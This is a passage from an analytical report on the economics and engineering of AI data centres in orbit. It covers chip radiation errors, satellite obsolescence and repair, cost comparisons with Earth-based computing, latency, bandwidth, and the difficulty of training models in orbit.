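| Undetected error while running a model | 14–20 rad | 35–49 days per chip |
| Memory error that the chip detects but can't correct | 44 rad | 3.5 months per chip |
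| Crash or restart caused by the host computer's memory | 400 rad | 2.7 years per host |
| Crash or restart caused by its processor | 450 rad | 3 years per host |

*(Intervals are the author's calculations.)*

The error rate in the second row is much higher than Forethought expected. Forethought estimated 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors a year for each GPU, while Google's test implies 3.4 a year for each TPU, which is at least 34 times as many. The chips are different, but not obviously by enough to explain the gap.

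These rates look tolerable for inference. At one request a second, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect about one undetected error in 3 million requests. Nishball and colleagues assume that radiation makes 5% of the computing in orbit unavailable at any time. That looks cautious, because an eight-chip computer would lose only about 0.3% of its time even if each detected error stopped the whole machine for an hour (author's calculation).

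Training differs because one wrong number can spread to every chip in the job. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of undetected errors, Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini, and Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to them, or one every nine days. In orbit, a job with as many chips as Llama 3's would have about 400 undetected errors a day at Trillium's rate (author's calculation). This comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of those errors would be harmless and Meta counted only the ones that interrupted its job. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs more study.

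No single protection covers every error. Error-correcting codes store extra bits, about 12.5% more in the standard scheme, so that memory can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. "Scrubbing" means rereading memory regularly and repairing single flips before a second occurs in the same block. Neither method catches the chip's arithmetic mistakes, and in Google's test the undetected errors came mainly from the chip's logic and its small on-chip memory. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends also running critical calculations more than once, checking outputs for nonsense and saving progress often. Running everything twice would halve the satellite's output, so operators will probably do it only for work where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

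### What a beam test can't show

The beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad a minute, so a chip could receive its five-year dose in 45 seconds to about six hours (author's calculation). The test didn't reproduce years of heat, ageing and radiation acting together. It also used a proton beam, while chips in orbit are exposed to cosmic rays, including heavy particles that deposit far more energy where they hit. These particles are rarer but more likely to cause a destructive latch-up.

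The sample was also tiny, and the 15 krad result comes from a single chip. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of chips fail, engineers would have to test about 300 without a failure (author's calculation). Results from one chip design are also a poor guide to the next. According to Forethought, NASA has tested Nvidia GPUs to 6 krad with no permanent failures, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn that the newest manufacturing processes have broken a long trend towards chips that are less sensitive to radiation.

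Flights provide better evidence, but so far they involve very few chips. Starcloud-1 ran its models in December 2025, four to eight weeks after launch, so its H100 was working at about the time an unprotected chip would fail according to BCG's figure. The four TPUs on Google's prototype bring the total to five data centre chips. The chance of all five working for a full year would be 62% at a failure rate of 9% a year and 86% at a rate of 3% (author's calculations). Telling those rates apart would require a fleet of hundreds of chips, with its failures published.

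### Old chips in working satellites

Satellites usually last five to seven years, and their chips are out of date after about five. Consultancies disagree about how much ageing chips matter. STL Partners points out in *Can orbital data centres overcome terrestrial constraints?* that Nvidia releases new GPUs every two years, so a satellite would spend most of a five-year life with chips behind the latest generation. Altman Solon sees an advantage in running chips until they fail, rather than replacing them early as is common on Earth.

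Once a satellite is in orbit its power is free, so the operator should keep an old chip running as long as it earns more than the cost of operating the satellite. But its earnings will fall as newer chips make computing cheaper. In an example of Turyshev's, chips on Earth improve by 20% a year and the fleet loses 10% of its capacity a year. Over a satellite's five-year life, the losses alone raise the cost of computing to 1.27 times what it would otherwise be. Including the chips' declining value relative to the newest ones raises it to 1.93 times. Chips already installed on Earth also fall behind newer ones, so only part of this increase is due to being in orbit. The disadvantage specific to orbit is that operators can't put new chips in an old satellite as they can in an old building on Earth.

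### When a repair would pay

Robots could in principle do the same in space. Astronauts replaced instruments and electronics on the Hubble Space Telescope, and in 2007 an American test mission, Orbital Express, used a robotic arm to change a battery and a computer on satellites built for the purpose. In 2020 and 2021, two Northrop Grumman spacecraft docked with ageing communications satellites and took over their steering, which extended the satellites' lives without repairing anything inside them. Routinely repairing thousands of computing satellites is a much bigger task. BCG thinks it is more than ten years away, while Nishball and colleagues assume that, from 2032, robotics will help satellites last ten years instead of five.

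Replacing one GPU would almost never be worth the cost of a visit, since it would restore perhaps a hundredth of a satellite's output. Repair makes more sense when one cheap shared part has disabled a nearly new satellite. If computing loses value at 20% a year, a satellite that fails after one year still has 71% of its five-year value left. That falls to 29% after three years and 13% after four (author's calculations). Early failures are therefore the best candidates for repair. A servicing craft could reach many of them cheaply if the satellites shared a dawn-dusk orbit, because it wouldn't have to change the plane of its orbit.

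Obsolescence makes it pointless to fit a five-year-old satellite with more of the same chips, but it strengthens the case for replacing the whole computer. Forethought expects the work chips do per watt to increase 5 to 10 times every few years. Launching a new computer with Kyber Galaxy's mass would mean launching less than a fifth of the mass of a new BCG satellite, not counting the servicing craft (author's calculation). But by then the old satellite's solar array would produce only two-thirds of its original power, and thrusters like Starlink's would be at the end of their rated life. The swap would work only if the operator had originally paid for a longer-lived satellite with a computer that a robot could remove.

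Cheaper launches would weaken the case for repair. Launching a two-tonne replacement satellite costs $3 million at $1,500 per kilogram, but $200,000 at $100 per kilogram (author's calculation). If Starship reaches the lower price, most of the savings from repair would have to come from not building a new satellite.

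## What a megawatt of computing costs in orbit and on Earth

Spare chips and replacement satellites add to the price of computing in orbit. Elbert and colleagues compared the total cost of ownership in orbit and on Earth, which includes everything an operator spends to buy, house, power, run and replace its equipment. They estimated that a megawatt of computing costs $660 million to $750 million over 20 years in orbit, and $230 million to $300 million on Earth. Orbit costs 2.9 times as much by the low estimates and 2.5 times as much by the high ones, in line with their published range of 2.5 to 3 times.

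In orbit, most of the cost is equipment. GPUs make up about half of the total and launch about a fifth. Computer Weekly reports slightly higher shares from the June white paper, with up to 55% for GPUs and around 22% for launch. On Earth, the operator also pays for decades of electricity, cooling, water and maintenance.

BCG then tested how the premium would change with cheaper launches, lighter satellites, different electricity prices on Earth and fewer failures.

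| Scenario | Launch cost | Satellite weight | Failure rate | Cost premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | About $1,500 per kg | About 20 kg per kW | Apparently 30% | 2.5x–3x |
| Realistic, in 5 to 10 years | 67% lower | 50% lower | 30% | 1.8x |
| | | | 20% | 1.6x |
| | | | 10% | 1.5x |
| Full Starship economics, larger satellites | Not given | Not given | 10% | 1.2x |
| | | | 5% | 1.1x |

### Rebuilding the total

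BCG doesn't show how it calculated the launch cost, but its other figures lead to the same result. A megawatt of its satellites weighs 20 tonnes, which costs $30 million to launch at $1,500 per kilogram. If the equipment lasts five years, the operator has to launch four generations over 20 years, for $120 million. Launching 30% more satellites to make up for failures raises the cost to $156 million (author's calculations). That is 22% of $705 million, the midpoint of the orbital range, and matches the share in the white paper. Without the extra satellites, the share would be 17%. Today's premium therefore probably already includes the 30% failure rate.

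If GPUs account for half of the $705 million and launch costs $156 million, about $196 million is left for building and running the satellites. The realistic scenario can be reconstructed from these figures by assuming that chips cost the same as today and that halving a satellite's weight also halves the cost of building and running it. A lower failure rate reduces all three costs, because the operator buys fewer extra satellites and fewer chips to go in them.

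| Cost per MW over 20 years | Today | Realistic, 30% failures | Realistic, 20% | Realistic, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $353 million | $353 million | $325 million | $298 million |
| Launch | $156 million | $26 million | $24 million | $22 million |
| Building and running satellites | $196 million | $98 million | $91 million | $83 million |
| Total | $705 million | $477 million | $440 million | $403 million |
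| Divided by $265 million on Earth | 2.7x | 1.8x | 1.7x | 1.5x |
| BCG's published premium | 2.5x–3x | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.5x |

*(Author's reconstruction, from the midpoints of BCG's ranges.)*

The match is close enough to suggest that BCG did something similar. The one mismatch, 1.7x against 1.6x, could come from rounding.

In BCG's realistic scenario, the launch price falls to about $500 per kilogram, at which point launch makes up only about 5% of the total cost in the reconstruction. A further fall to the roughly $100 that BCG eventually expects would therefore save only another $21 million per megawatt and lower the premium from 1.8x to 1.7x (author's calculation). Weight matters more at today's launch price. If the first satellites weigh 40 kg per kilowatt, as independent designs suggest, the launch bill doubles and today's premium rises to 3.2x (author's calculation).

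The most optimistic scenario is harder to reproduce. At a premium of 1.2x, the total cost in orbit is about $318 million, but the chips alone would cost $298 million with 10% extra. That leaves $20 million to build, launch and run four generations of satellites. At a premium of 1.1x with 5% extra, only $7 million is left (author's calculations). In these cases BCG must be assuming cheaper chips, more expensive electricity on Earth, or both.

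### Why the chip bill looks too high

Half of the orbital total, $330 million to $375 million, is more than the full cost of a megawatt on Earth, including chips. Nishball and colleagues expect servers for orbit to cost nearly the same as servers for the ground. *Space-Based Data Centres*, from the Technical University of Munich, lists the cost of computing hardware as one of three economic barriers to computing in orbit. Data centres on Earth have to buy that hardware too, so its price is a disadvantage for orbit only if orbit needs more of it or wears it out sooner.

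The 30% extra satellites account for much, but not all, of the difference. Without them, the chips in orbit would cost $254 million to $288 million, which is still nearly as much as the Earth total and, at the low end, exceeds it (author's calculations).

The price per generation looks high as well. Spread over four generations with 30% extra, the chip bill comes to $63 million to $72 million per megawatt each time. Nishball and colleagues price a 30.5-kilowatt cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs at about $981,000, including networking and storage, or $32 million per megawatt (author's calculations). Other published prices are lower still:

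- Forethought uses $25.6 million per megawatt.
- *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), an article on launch costs, quotes the property firm JLL's figure of up to $25 million.
- *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives $12 million to $20 million.

BCG's chip price for Earth also seems high. At the costs Nishball and colleagues give, the building, electricity and upkeep for a megawatt come to about $36 million over 20 years. Subtracting that from $265 million leaves $229 million for chips, or $57 million per generation (author's calculations). An expensive building can't explain the gap. Werlé, Hamady and colleagues (2025), in *AI Data Centers*, a BCG white paper that shares two authors with the August article, wrote that investors look for sites where the building and its basic systems cost less than $10 million per megawatt.

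BCG could have reached its chip bill in several ways:

- **Financing.** The total may include the cost of borrowing. Paying for chips over five years at the rates Nishball and colleagues use would add 43% in orbit and 28% on Earth. Their $32 million would become $46 million in orbit, still well short of $63 million (author's calculations).
- **Future prices.** A 20-year total includes chips that nobody has designed yet, and BCG may expect each generation to cost more per megawatt.
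- **Special chips for orbit.** The space-qualified chips that BCG mentions might cost more than ordinary ones.
- **Different lifetimes.** BCG may let chips on Earth run longer than five years, or replace those in orbit sooner. Replacing them every three years at $32 million would cost $279 million with 30% extra (author's calculation), but the white paper gave five years.

No single item on this list closes the gap, so BCG probably combined at least two of them.

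The next table shows the premium if chips cost the same in orbit and on Earth. It keeps the reconstructed costs of launching, building and running the satellites, and sets non-chip costs on Earth at $36 million.

| | BCG's published totals | Both sites pay $68 million per MW | Both sites pay $32 million per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth total | $265 million | $307 million | $165 million |
| Orbital total today | $705 million | $705 million | $520 million |
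| Premium today | 2.7x | 2.3x | 3.2x |
| Realistic, 30% failures | 1.8x | 1.6x | 1.8x |
| Realistic, 10% failures | 1.5x | 1.3x | 1.5x |

*(Author's calculations.)*

A megawatt of computing still costs 1.5 times as much in orbit as on Earth if chips cost what Nishball and colleagues say they do. The ratio falls to 1.3 if chips are as expensive as the orbital total implies and operators on Earth pay the same price. More expensive chips lower the ratio because they add the same amount to both totals, which makes the satellite a smaller share of the orbital cost. The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) gives a similar example, with costs before chips of about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on Earth, a ratio of 4.4. Adding $32 per watt for chips to each side reduces the ratio to 2.2 (author's calculations).

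### What the other models compare

Published estimates for today run from 1.5x to 4.4x, partly because the analysts measure different things.

The highest estimate comes from Nishball and colleagues, who calculate that running one GPU for an hour in 2026 costs $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on Earth. For the AI model they tested, a billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) would cost $590 in orbit and $135 on Earth. Their satellite costs about three times as much up front as its equivalent on the ground, $4.1 million against $1.4 million. The ratio is higher per hour because the satellite lasts five years and a building lasts 15. They also assume a higher cost of capital (the yearly return that lenders and investors require) in orbit, 15% against 10.3% on Earth, because orbit is riskier.

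Wood Mackenzie's *Orbital Data Centres Cost Three Times More Than Terrestrial Alternatives* estimates that building one gigawatt in orbit would cost $170 billion. That is more than three times the cost on Earth, a ratio close to the up-front figure above. Launch and satellites make up about 60% of the total. These numbers raise the same puzzle as BCG's. The other 40% is $68 billion, but Wood Mackenzie says orbit needs a 70% cost reduction to match Earth, which implies that a complete data centre on Earth costs only about $51 billion (author's calculations). Even if satellites and launches were free, the total would fall by only about 60%. Falling launch costs therefore can't deliver the 70% reduction by themselves, although Wood Mackenzie mentions no other source of savings.

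Bain & Company, another consultancy, has the lowest estimate for today, with a 100-megawatt system in orbit costing about 50% more per kilowatt than one on Earth. It assumes that chips cost about the same in both places. However, its launch figures are inconsistent. It says a gigawatt would need roughly 1,000 Falcon 9 launches of about 23 tonnes each, or 23 tonnes per megawatt. At its launch cost of $600 per kilogram, that is $14 million per megawatt. Yet it also says that launch would cost more than the chips, which by other estimates cost $25 million to $32 million per megawatt. Launch would cost more than that, at $35 million, if the price were $1,500 per kilogram. With that price and the Earth costs from Nishball and colleagues, a system in orbit would cost about 2 times as much as one on Earth, instead of 1.5 times (author's calculations).

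Forethought's estimate is the most favourable to orbit, but it uses future launch prices rather than today's. Over five years, a gigawatt of computing on Earth with a grid connection costs $37.6 billion. In orbit it costs $48.2 billion with launch at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The $100 and $50 cases also assume lighter equipment. An off-grid site on Earth costs $36.8 billion with solar panels and gas turbines, or $42.5 billion with solar panels and enough batteries to do without gas.

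| Source | What it compares | Chip price per MW | Satellite life | Cost of capital | Orbit compared with Earth | When orbit matches Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | Total over 20 years | $63–72 million in orbit (implied) | About 5 years | Not given | 2.5x–3x today, 1.5x in a decade | Not expected |
| Nishball and colleagues | Cost per GPU-hour | $32 million | 5 years, then 10 from 2032 | 15% in orbit, 10.3% on Earth | 4.4x in 2026 | About 2040 |
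| Forethought | Total over 5 years | $25.6 million | 5 years | Not given | 1.3x, 0.9x and 0.8x in future cases | 3 to 5 years, if Starship stays on track |
| Wood Mackenzie | Cost to build | Not given | Not given | Not given | More than 3x today | After a 70% cost reduction |
| Bain & Company | Cost per kW | Same in both places | 5 years for chips | Not given | 1.5x today | Mid-2030s |

*(The ratios for Nishball and colleagues and for Forethought are the author's calculations.)*

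The parity dates depend on different conditions. Nishball and colleagues expect orbit to cost only about 30% more than Earth by the early 2030s and to match it around 2040. They call even this base case optimistic. It assumes that engineers will have largely solved the problems of radiation and chip failure by then, and that demand for AI will stay very strong. In a second case, named after Elon Musk, building on Earth becomes much harder and more expensive, and orbit comes close to parity by the early 2030s. Forethought's date depends mostly on Starship and comes from comparing future satellites with present-day data centres on Earth.

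### The price of the satellite

The estimates differ most on the cost of building a satellite, excluding chips and launch. Few of the sources state this cost, but their other figures imply it.

| Source | Cost to build, per MW | Cost to build, per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | $49 million | About $1,500 |
| BCG, today, including operations | $38 million | About $1,900 |
| BCG, realistic scenario, including operations | $19 million | About $1,900 |
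| *The $200/kg Threshold* | $8 million | About $190 |
| Forethought, at $250 per kg launch | $5–6 million | About $120–150 |

*(Author's calculations, except for the $8 million, which is the article's own assumption.)*

The estimates differ by a factor of eight to ten per megawatt, which alone can decide whether orbit matches Earth on cost. In Forethought's $100 case, a satellite weighs about 35 kg per kilowatt, and a gigawatt in orbit costs slightly less than one on the grid. If the satellites instead cost $19 million per megawatt to build and run, as in BCG's realistic scenario, orbit costs 1.5 times as much as the grid (author's calculation). BCG's headline figure is also 1.5x, although its realistic scenario assumes launch costs five times as high.

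No company has published the cost of a working 100-kilowatt computing satellite, so it's unclear which end of the range is right. The figure from Nishball and colleagues is for one small satellite built in 2026, and a factory making tens of thousands a year should have much lower costs. The low-end figures depend on mass production that doesn't exist yet.

Turyshev instead calculates how much an operator could afford to spend. He estimates that the infrastructure for a kilowatt of computing on Earth costs $10,000 to $40,000. To match that, a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt must cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. Communications, operations and early failures would lower that limit further. Nishball and colleagues' figures imply a building cost of $1,500 per kilogram, which exceeds the limit even if launches are free. At Forethought's figure for building,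 a satellite could stay within the limit if launch cost $100 per kilogram. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports that Turyshev has since written more papers on launch, replacement costs and nuclear power in orbit, and on whether orbit can ever compete with Earth.

### What $200 per kilogram would achieve

Several companies and analysts treat $200 per kilogram as the launch price at which computing in orbit starts to make sense. The figure is often traced to Google's Suncatcher paper, in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues project that launch prices could fall that far by about 2035. At that price, they estimate, launching a satellite like a second-generation Starlink would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year it operates. That is comparable to the $570 to $3,000 a year that data centres in the United States pay for each kilowatt of power.

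Agüera y Arcas and colleagues don't claim that computing in orbit would cost the same as on Earth at that price, and they write that their comparison "does not constitute a full economic analysis". The $810 covers launch alone, so the operator would still have to pay for the solar array, the radiator and the rest of the satellite. Launch cost also depends on the type of satellite, ranging from $810 to $7,500 across the designs in the paper.

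*The $200/kg Threshold* adds some of the missing costs. Its reference design weighs 41.4 tonnes per megawatt and would cost $8.3 million to launch at $200 per kilogram. With $8 million for the satellite, the total is $16.3 million before chips, compared with $10 million to $14 million for a typical building on Earth. According to the article, launch prices probably need to fall to between $50 and $150 per kilogram for orbital computing to compete widely with computing on Earth. Bain & Company gives a similar range of $50 to $100. Launch cost also depends on weight. At $200 per kilogram, the article's lightest design costs $4.3 million per megawatt to launch and its heaviest costs $15.5 million.

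*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* presents launch cost as less of an obstacle. It calculates that launch would cost $2 billion per gigawatt at $200 per kilogram, compared with $35 billion to $60 billion to build a data centre on Earth. But this calculation uses Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt. At 40 kg per kilowatt, launch would cost $8 billion (author's calculation). The comparison also leaves out the cost of the satellites, while the figure for Earth covers the whole data centre, including chips.

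### Changing one input at a time

Nishball and colleagues publish enough detail for an outsider to rebuild their calculation. Each cost is spread over the equipment's life at the given cost of capital, as with a loan repaid monthly. That gives the following for one GPU-hour in 2026:

| | Orbit | Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $2.00 | $1.81 |
| Satellite and launch, or building | $6.29 | $0.36 |
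| Operations, including electricity on Earth | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| Total before spares | $8.64 | $2.37 |
| Total with spares and downtime | $10.91 | $2.49 |

*(Items don't add exactly because of rounding.)*

The last row adds 5% on Earth for spares. In orbit, 20% for spares and 5% downtime from radiation together add 26%.

The next table changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Orbit | Earth | Premium |
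|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.91 | $2.49 | 4.4x |
| Free launch | $6.81 | $2.49 | 2.7x |
| Launch at $250 per kg | $7.45 | $2.49 | 3.0x |
| Chips cost twice as much in both places | $13.44 | $4.39 | 3.1x |
| Satellite lasts 10 years, with new chips after 5 | $8.36 | $2.49 | 3.4x |
| Satellite weighs half as much, with no other savings | $8.86 | $2.49 | 3.6x |
| Satellite costs half as much to build | $8.99 | $2.49 | 3.6x |
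| Only 5% spares and no radiation downtime | $9.07 | $2.49 | 3.6x |
| Cost of capital 10.3% in orbit | $9.86 | $2.49 | 4.0x |
| Electricity on Earth costs twice as much | $10.91 | $2.68 | 4.1x |

*(Author's calculations, assuming a present launch price of $1,600 per kg. The 10-year case leaves out the cost of delivering the new chips.)*

At today's prices, launch affects the cost of computing in orbit more than any other single input, but even with free launches, orbit would cost 2.7 times as much as Earth. The ratio falls to 1.6 if launch costs $250 per kilogram, satellites cost half as much and last ten years, operations are cheaper, and capital costs the same as on Earth. Cutting spares to 5% and eliminating radiation downtime as well lowers it to 1.3 (author's calculations), about what Nishball and colleagues expect for the early 2030s.

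Failures add a percentage to the cost of the chips, so they matter more as everything else gets cheaper. With the same cost of capital as on Earth, chips in orbit would cost $1.80 an hour. Spares and downtime add 26%, which brings that to $2.27. The complete cost on Earth is $2.49, which leaves 22 cents an hour to build, launch and run the satellite (author's calculation). Unless chips in orbit become nearly as reliable as repairable ones on the ground, orbit can match today's cost on Earth only if satellites and launches are almost free.

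### Why cheap power saves so little

Constant sunlight saves little money because electricity is a small part of what computing costs on Earth. Nishball and colleagues assume a price of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. With cooling and other overheads, electricity comes to about 18 cents of the $2.37 cost of a GPU-hour before spares, or less than 8%. Chips and servers make up 76% (author's calculations). *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* puts a gigawatt data centre's energy bill at about $0.6 billion a year, or $3 billion over five years, compared with at least $35 billion to build it.

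Even if energy in orbit cost a tenth as much as on land, as Starcloud projects, the saving would therefore be about 7% of the total cost (author's calculation). Electricity on Earth would have to cost about $4 per kilowatt-hour, 46 times the assumed price, to offset today's premium for computing in orbit, and about nine times the assumed price to offset BCG's future premium of 1.5x (author's calculations).

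Solar power in orbit may well become cheap. Forethought calculates that it would cost the same as off-grid solar power on Earth once launch costs fall to about $250 per kilogram. At $50 per kilogram, orbital solar power would cost $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour, less than any source on Earth today. But in Forethought's estimate for a grid-connected data centre, chips make up $25.6 billion of the $37.6 billion five-year cost. Even if power, buildings, satellites and launches were free, an operator in orbit could save at most 32% of that total (author's calculation).

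The price of power affects the comparison more where a company can't get a grid connection. Forethought estimates that round-the-clock off-grid power costs $128 per megawatt-hour from solar panels backed by gas, and $463 from solar panels and batteries alone. At $128, today's premium for orbit falls from 4.4x to 4.2x. At $463, more than five times the price Nishball and colleagues assume, their estimate of the cost on Earth rises to $3.30 an hour and the premium falls to 3.3x (author's calculations).

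## Which AI work could run in orbit

BCG expects computing in orbit to cost about 1.5 times as much as on Earth even after a decade of progress, so customers will need a reason other than price to buy it. Elbert and colleagues see such a reason for three types of work: latency-tolerant inference, sovereign workloads, and processing data that satellites collect. The forecast depends mostly on latency-tolerant inference. If the other two types brought in little revenue, orbital computing would need a 22% to 38% share of that work.

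Latency-tolerant inference covers jobs such as reviewing contracts, translating and tagging documents in bulk, running scientific models, and generating images and video. BCG leaves out interactive assistants because of the delay in reaching a satellite, but that exclusion looks too strict.

### How much delay orbit adds

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes overhead only around sunrise and sunset. At other times, lasers have to relay a request to a satellite above the line between day and night. The users farthest from that line are near the equator at noon or midnight, a quarter of the way round the world. At an altitude of 600 km, that distance is about 11,000 km, which light covers in 37 milliseconds. Including the trips up and down, a request and its answer would take at least 77 milliseconds to travel, or 114 if the relay route were 50% longer than the direct one. For a user in London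 at noon on the equinox, the figures are 35 and 51 milliseconds (author's calculations).

*Deep Tech to Space* (Weiss, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026), a study that supported work by the European Space Agency (ESA), found somewhat longer delays in a simulation of 200 satellites with lasers that reach 3,000 km. A message between two satellites took 7.9 hops and 63 milliseconds on average, and 122 milliseconds at worst. Waiting for a reply would double those times. But the average includes satellites on opposite sides of the Earth, and an operator would normally send a request to a closer one.

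Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, told McKinsey that people generally don't notice delays below about 200 milliseconds. He thinks almost all inference could run in orbit, including chat, search and customer-service voice agents. He excludes jobs that need a response within about 50 milliseconds, such as high-frequency trading and some games. Johnston is selling the service, but the distances signals would travel are short enough to support his claim about delays.

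BCG's other publications also support him. According to Computer Weekly, the June white paper applied the same 50-millisecond limit to the real-time work that would stay on Earth. In a report on satellite internet, BCG says low-orbit connections have a delay of tens of milliseconds and calls the difference from fibre or 5G "invisible" in most consumer uses, including interactive ones.

AI agents work through a task in many steps, so the delay would affect them more often. An agent in orbit would have to contact Earth each time it opened a web page or ran a customer's software. Even so, 500 such calls at 114 milliseconds each would add less than a minute to the job (author's calculation).

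If interactive work counts, more of the market could run in orbit, so a smaller share of that eligible work would have to run there to meet BCG's forecast. If 80% of the market were technically eligible, the required share would be 13% to 19% of that 80% (author's calculation).

### Getting data up and down

Text needs very little bandwidth. The costs that Nishball and colleagues publish imply that one GPU handles about 5,000 tokens a second. A 100-kilowatt satellite with 52 of those GPUs would handle about 270,000 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is 9 megabits a second, less than 1% of the capacity of the slowest radio link in BCG's range of 1 to 10 gigabits a second. Even if every GPU produced high-definition video in real time, at 8 megabits a second each, the satellite would need only 0.4 gigabits a second (author's calculations).

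Jobs with large inputs suit orbit less well. Sending up a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of video at 10 gigabits a second would take about nine days (author's calculation). Bulk tagging, which is on BCG's list, therefore suits orbit much better for text than for a film archive.

Without a relay, a satellite can send data only during short passes over a ground station. Weiss and colleagues say that satellites in sun-synchronous orbits typically send tens to hundreds of megabits a second. The table assumes a ten-minute pass, about the longest at an altitude of 600 km.

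| Link to the ground | Speed | Data sent in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical satellite today | 0.1 gigabits a second | 7.5 gigabytes |
| Radio, BCG's range | 1–10 gigabits a second | 75–750 gigabytes |
| Laser, NASA demonstration | 200 gigabits a second | 15,000 gigabytes |

*(Data volumes are the author's calculations.)*

The laser figure comes from NASA's TBIRD mission, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe as the leader in the field. Clouds can block a laser, so an operator needs ground stations in places with different weather. If each station had clear skies 60% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of four would be clear 97% of the time (author's calculation). Radio gets through clouds more reliably, but the higher frequencies that could carry more data need extra power to get through the atmosphere, according to BCG.

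If satellites relay data to one another, they don't have to wait until they pass over a ground station. Starlink's lasers carry about 100 gigabits a second over distances of up to 5,400 km. At that speed, a satellite could receive a new model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 80 seconds, assuming one byte per parameter (author's calculation). Weiss and colleagues assume that a laser terminal has to shut down when it points within 30 degrees of the Sun. In a dawn-dusk orbit, this should rarely affect links between satellites that follow one another, because those links point well away from the Sun.

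The satellite also has to be big enough for the model. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates that eight copies of a trillion-parameter model would need a handful of racks. So one copy should fit on a satellite with about a rack of chips and wouldn't need fast links to other satellites.

### Why a patient customer would pay more

The strongest case against BCG's forecast is commercial. For customers who don't mind waiting, orbit has to compete with the cheapest computing anywhere on Earth, because their jobs can run far from cities, where power is cheap, or at night on chips that would otherwise be idle. If such a customer could get 20% off the average price on Earth, orbit at 1.5 times the average would cost about 1.9 times what they would pay on the ground.

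At 1.5 times the price on Earth, the $240 billion to $320 billion a year in BCG's forecast would buy computing that costs $160 billion to $213 billion on Earth. Customers would pay an extra $80 billion to $107 billion a year (author's calculations).

Apart from a shortage of sites on Earth, the best argument that work would run in orbit despite the higher cost is that most customers wouldn't choose where it runs. Someone who pays an AI company to translate documents doesn't choose the data centre, and the company can spread the extra cost over all its work. If computing in orbit cost 1.5 times as much as on Earth, one-eighth of the revenue would buy 8.7% of the world's AI computing, and running that share in orbit would raise average costs by only about 4%. SpaceX also owns an AI company, xAI, and could send work to its own satellites without persuading an outside customer.

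This reply works best if nearly every AI company uses orbit. If all the demand came from companies with a quarter of the world's AI computing, they would have to run 35% of their work in orbit. Their average costs would rise by 17% (author's calculations), so competitors on the ground could undercut them.

BCG expects companies that own the whole chain, from rocket to AI model, to save money by keeping the profit that each supplier would otherwise take. But chips make up about three-quarters of the cost in the reconstruction of BCG's 1.5x scenario, and SpaceX plans to fly Nvidia's chips. Cutting all non-chip costs by a third would lower the premium only to about 1.4x (author's calculation).

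Other consultancies expect less from this kind of work. Analysys Mason's *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer* predicts that limited supply and high prices will restrict demand to governments, defence and other high-value niches. Altman Solon expects much the same three types of work as BCG to move to orbit first, but lists satellite data first and latency-tolerant AI last. Latency-tolerant inference easily meets the technical requirements for running in orbit, but few customers have a reason to move it there at 1.5 times the price.

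### Why training is hard to move

Starcloud's 2024 white paper was titled *Why we should train AI in space*, but Johnston now describes the company's planned fleet as primarily for inference. Forethought also expects orbital data centers to run only inference, at least at first, because the links between satellites will be slow.

In the usual training method, each rack holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. The racks then average their proposed changes to the model. None can start the next step until the averaging is finished, so slow links between racks delay every chip.

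*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* compares 8,000 racks on Earth with 8,000 satellites, each with about as much computing power as one rack. Each system trains a trillion-parameter model on a million tokens per step. A step takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, which either system can do in 3 milliseconds. It also requires sending 12 terabytes from one half of the system to the other. The comparison covers satellites arranged in a flat grid, each linked to four others, and in a cube, each linked to six.

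| Network | Terabytes a second between halves | Time to exchange 12 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre on Earth | 28,800 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Cube, lasers like Starlink's | 10 | 1.2 seconds |
| Flat grid, lasers like Starlink's | 2.25 | 5.3 seconds |
| Cube, lasers 100 times faster | 1,000 | 12 milliseconds |
| Flat grid, lasers 100 times faster | 225 | 53 milliseconds |

*(Times, and speeds for the faster lasers, are the author's calculations from the study's figures.)*

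With lasers like Starlink's, the chips would be idle nearly all the time. The study roughly estimates that training in orbit would cost at least 100 times as much as on Earth, and considers it optimistic to expect competitive training even within ten years.

That may be too pessimistic, because a million tokens is a small step for such a large system. Meta used up to 16 million tokens per step when it trained Llama 3 405B. With 16 million, the calculations take 48 milliseconds and the exchange takes no longer than before. In a cube with the faster lasers, the exchange would take a quarter as long as the calculations. With lasers like Starlink's, it would still take 25 times as long in a cube and 110 times as long in a flat grid (author's calculations), so training in orbit depends on much faster lasers. These figures ignore the delay at each hop, and the usual averaging methods send data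 across the network more than once.

### What Suncatcher's cluster is meant to solve

Google designed its Suncatcher cluster to make those faster lasers possible. Fibre-optic equipment on Earth can already carry about 10 terabits a second, 100 times as much as a Starlink laser, but its receiver needs hundreds of microwatts of light. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance. After 5,000 km, the beam is at least 190 metres across, and a 10-centimetre telescope collects at most 1.6 microwatts.

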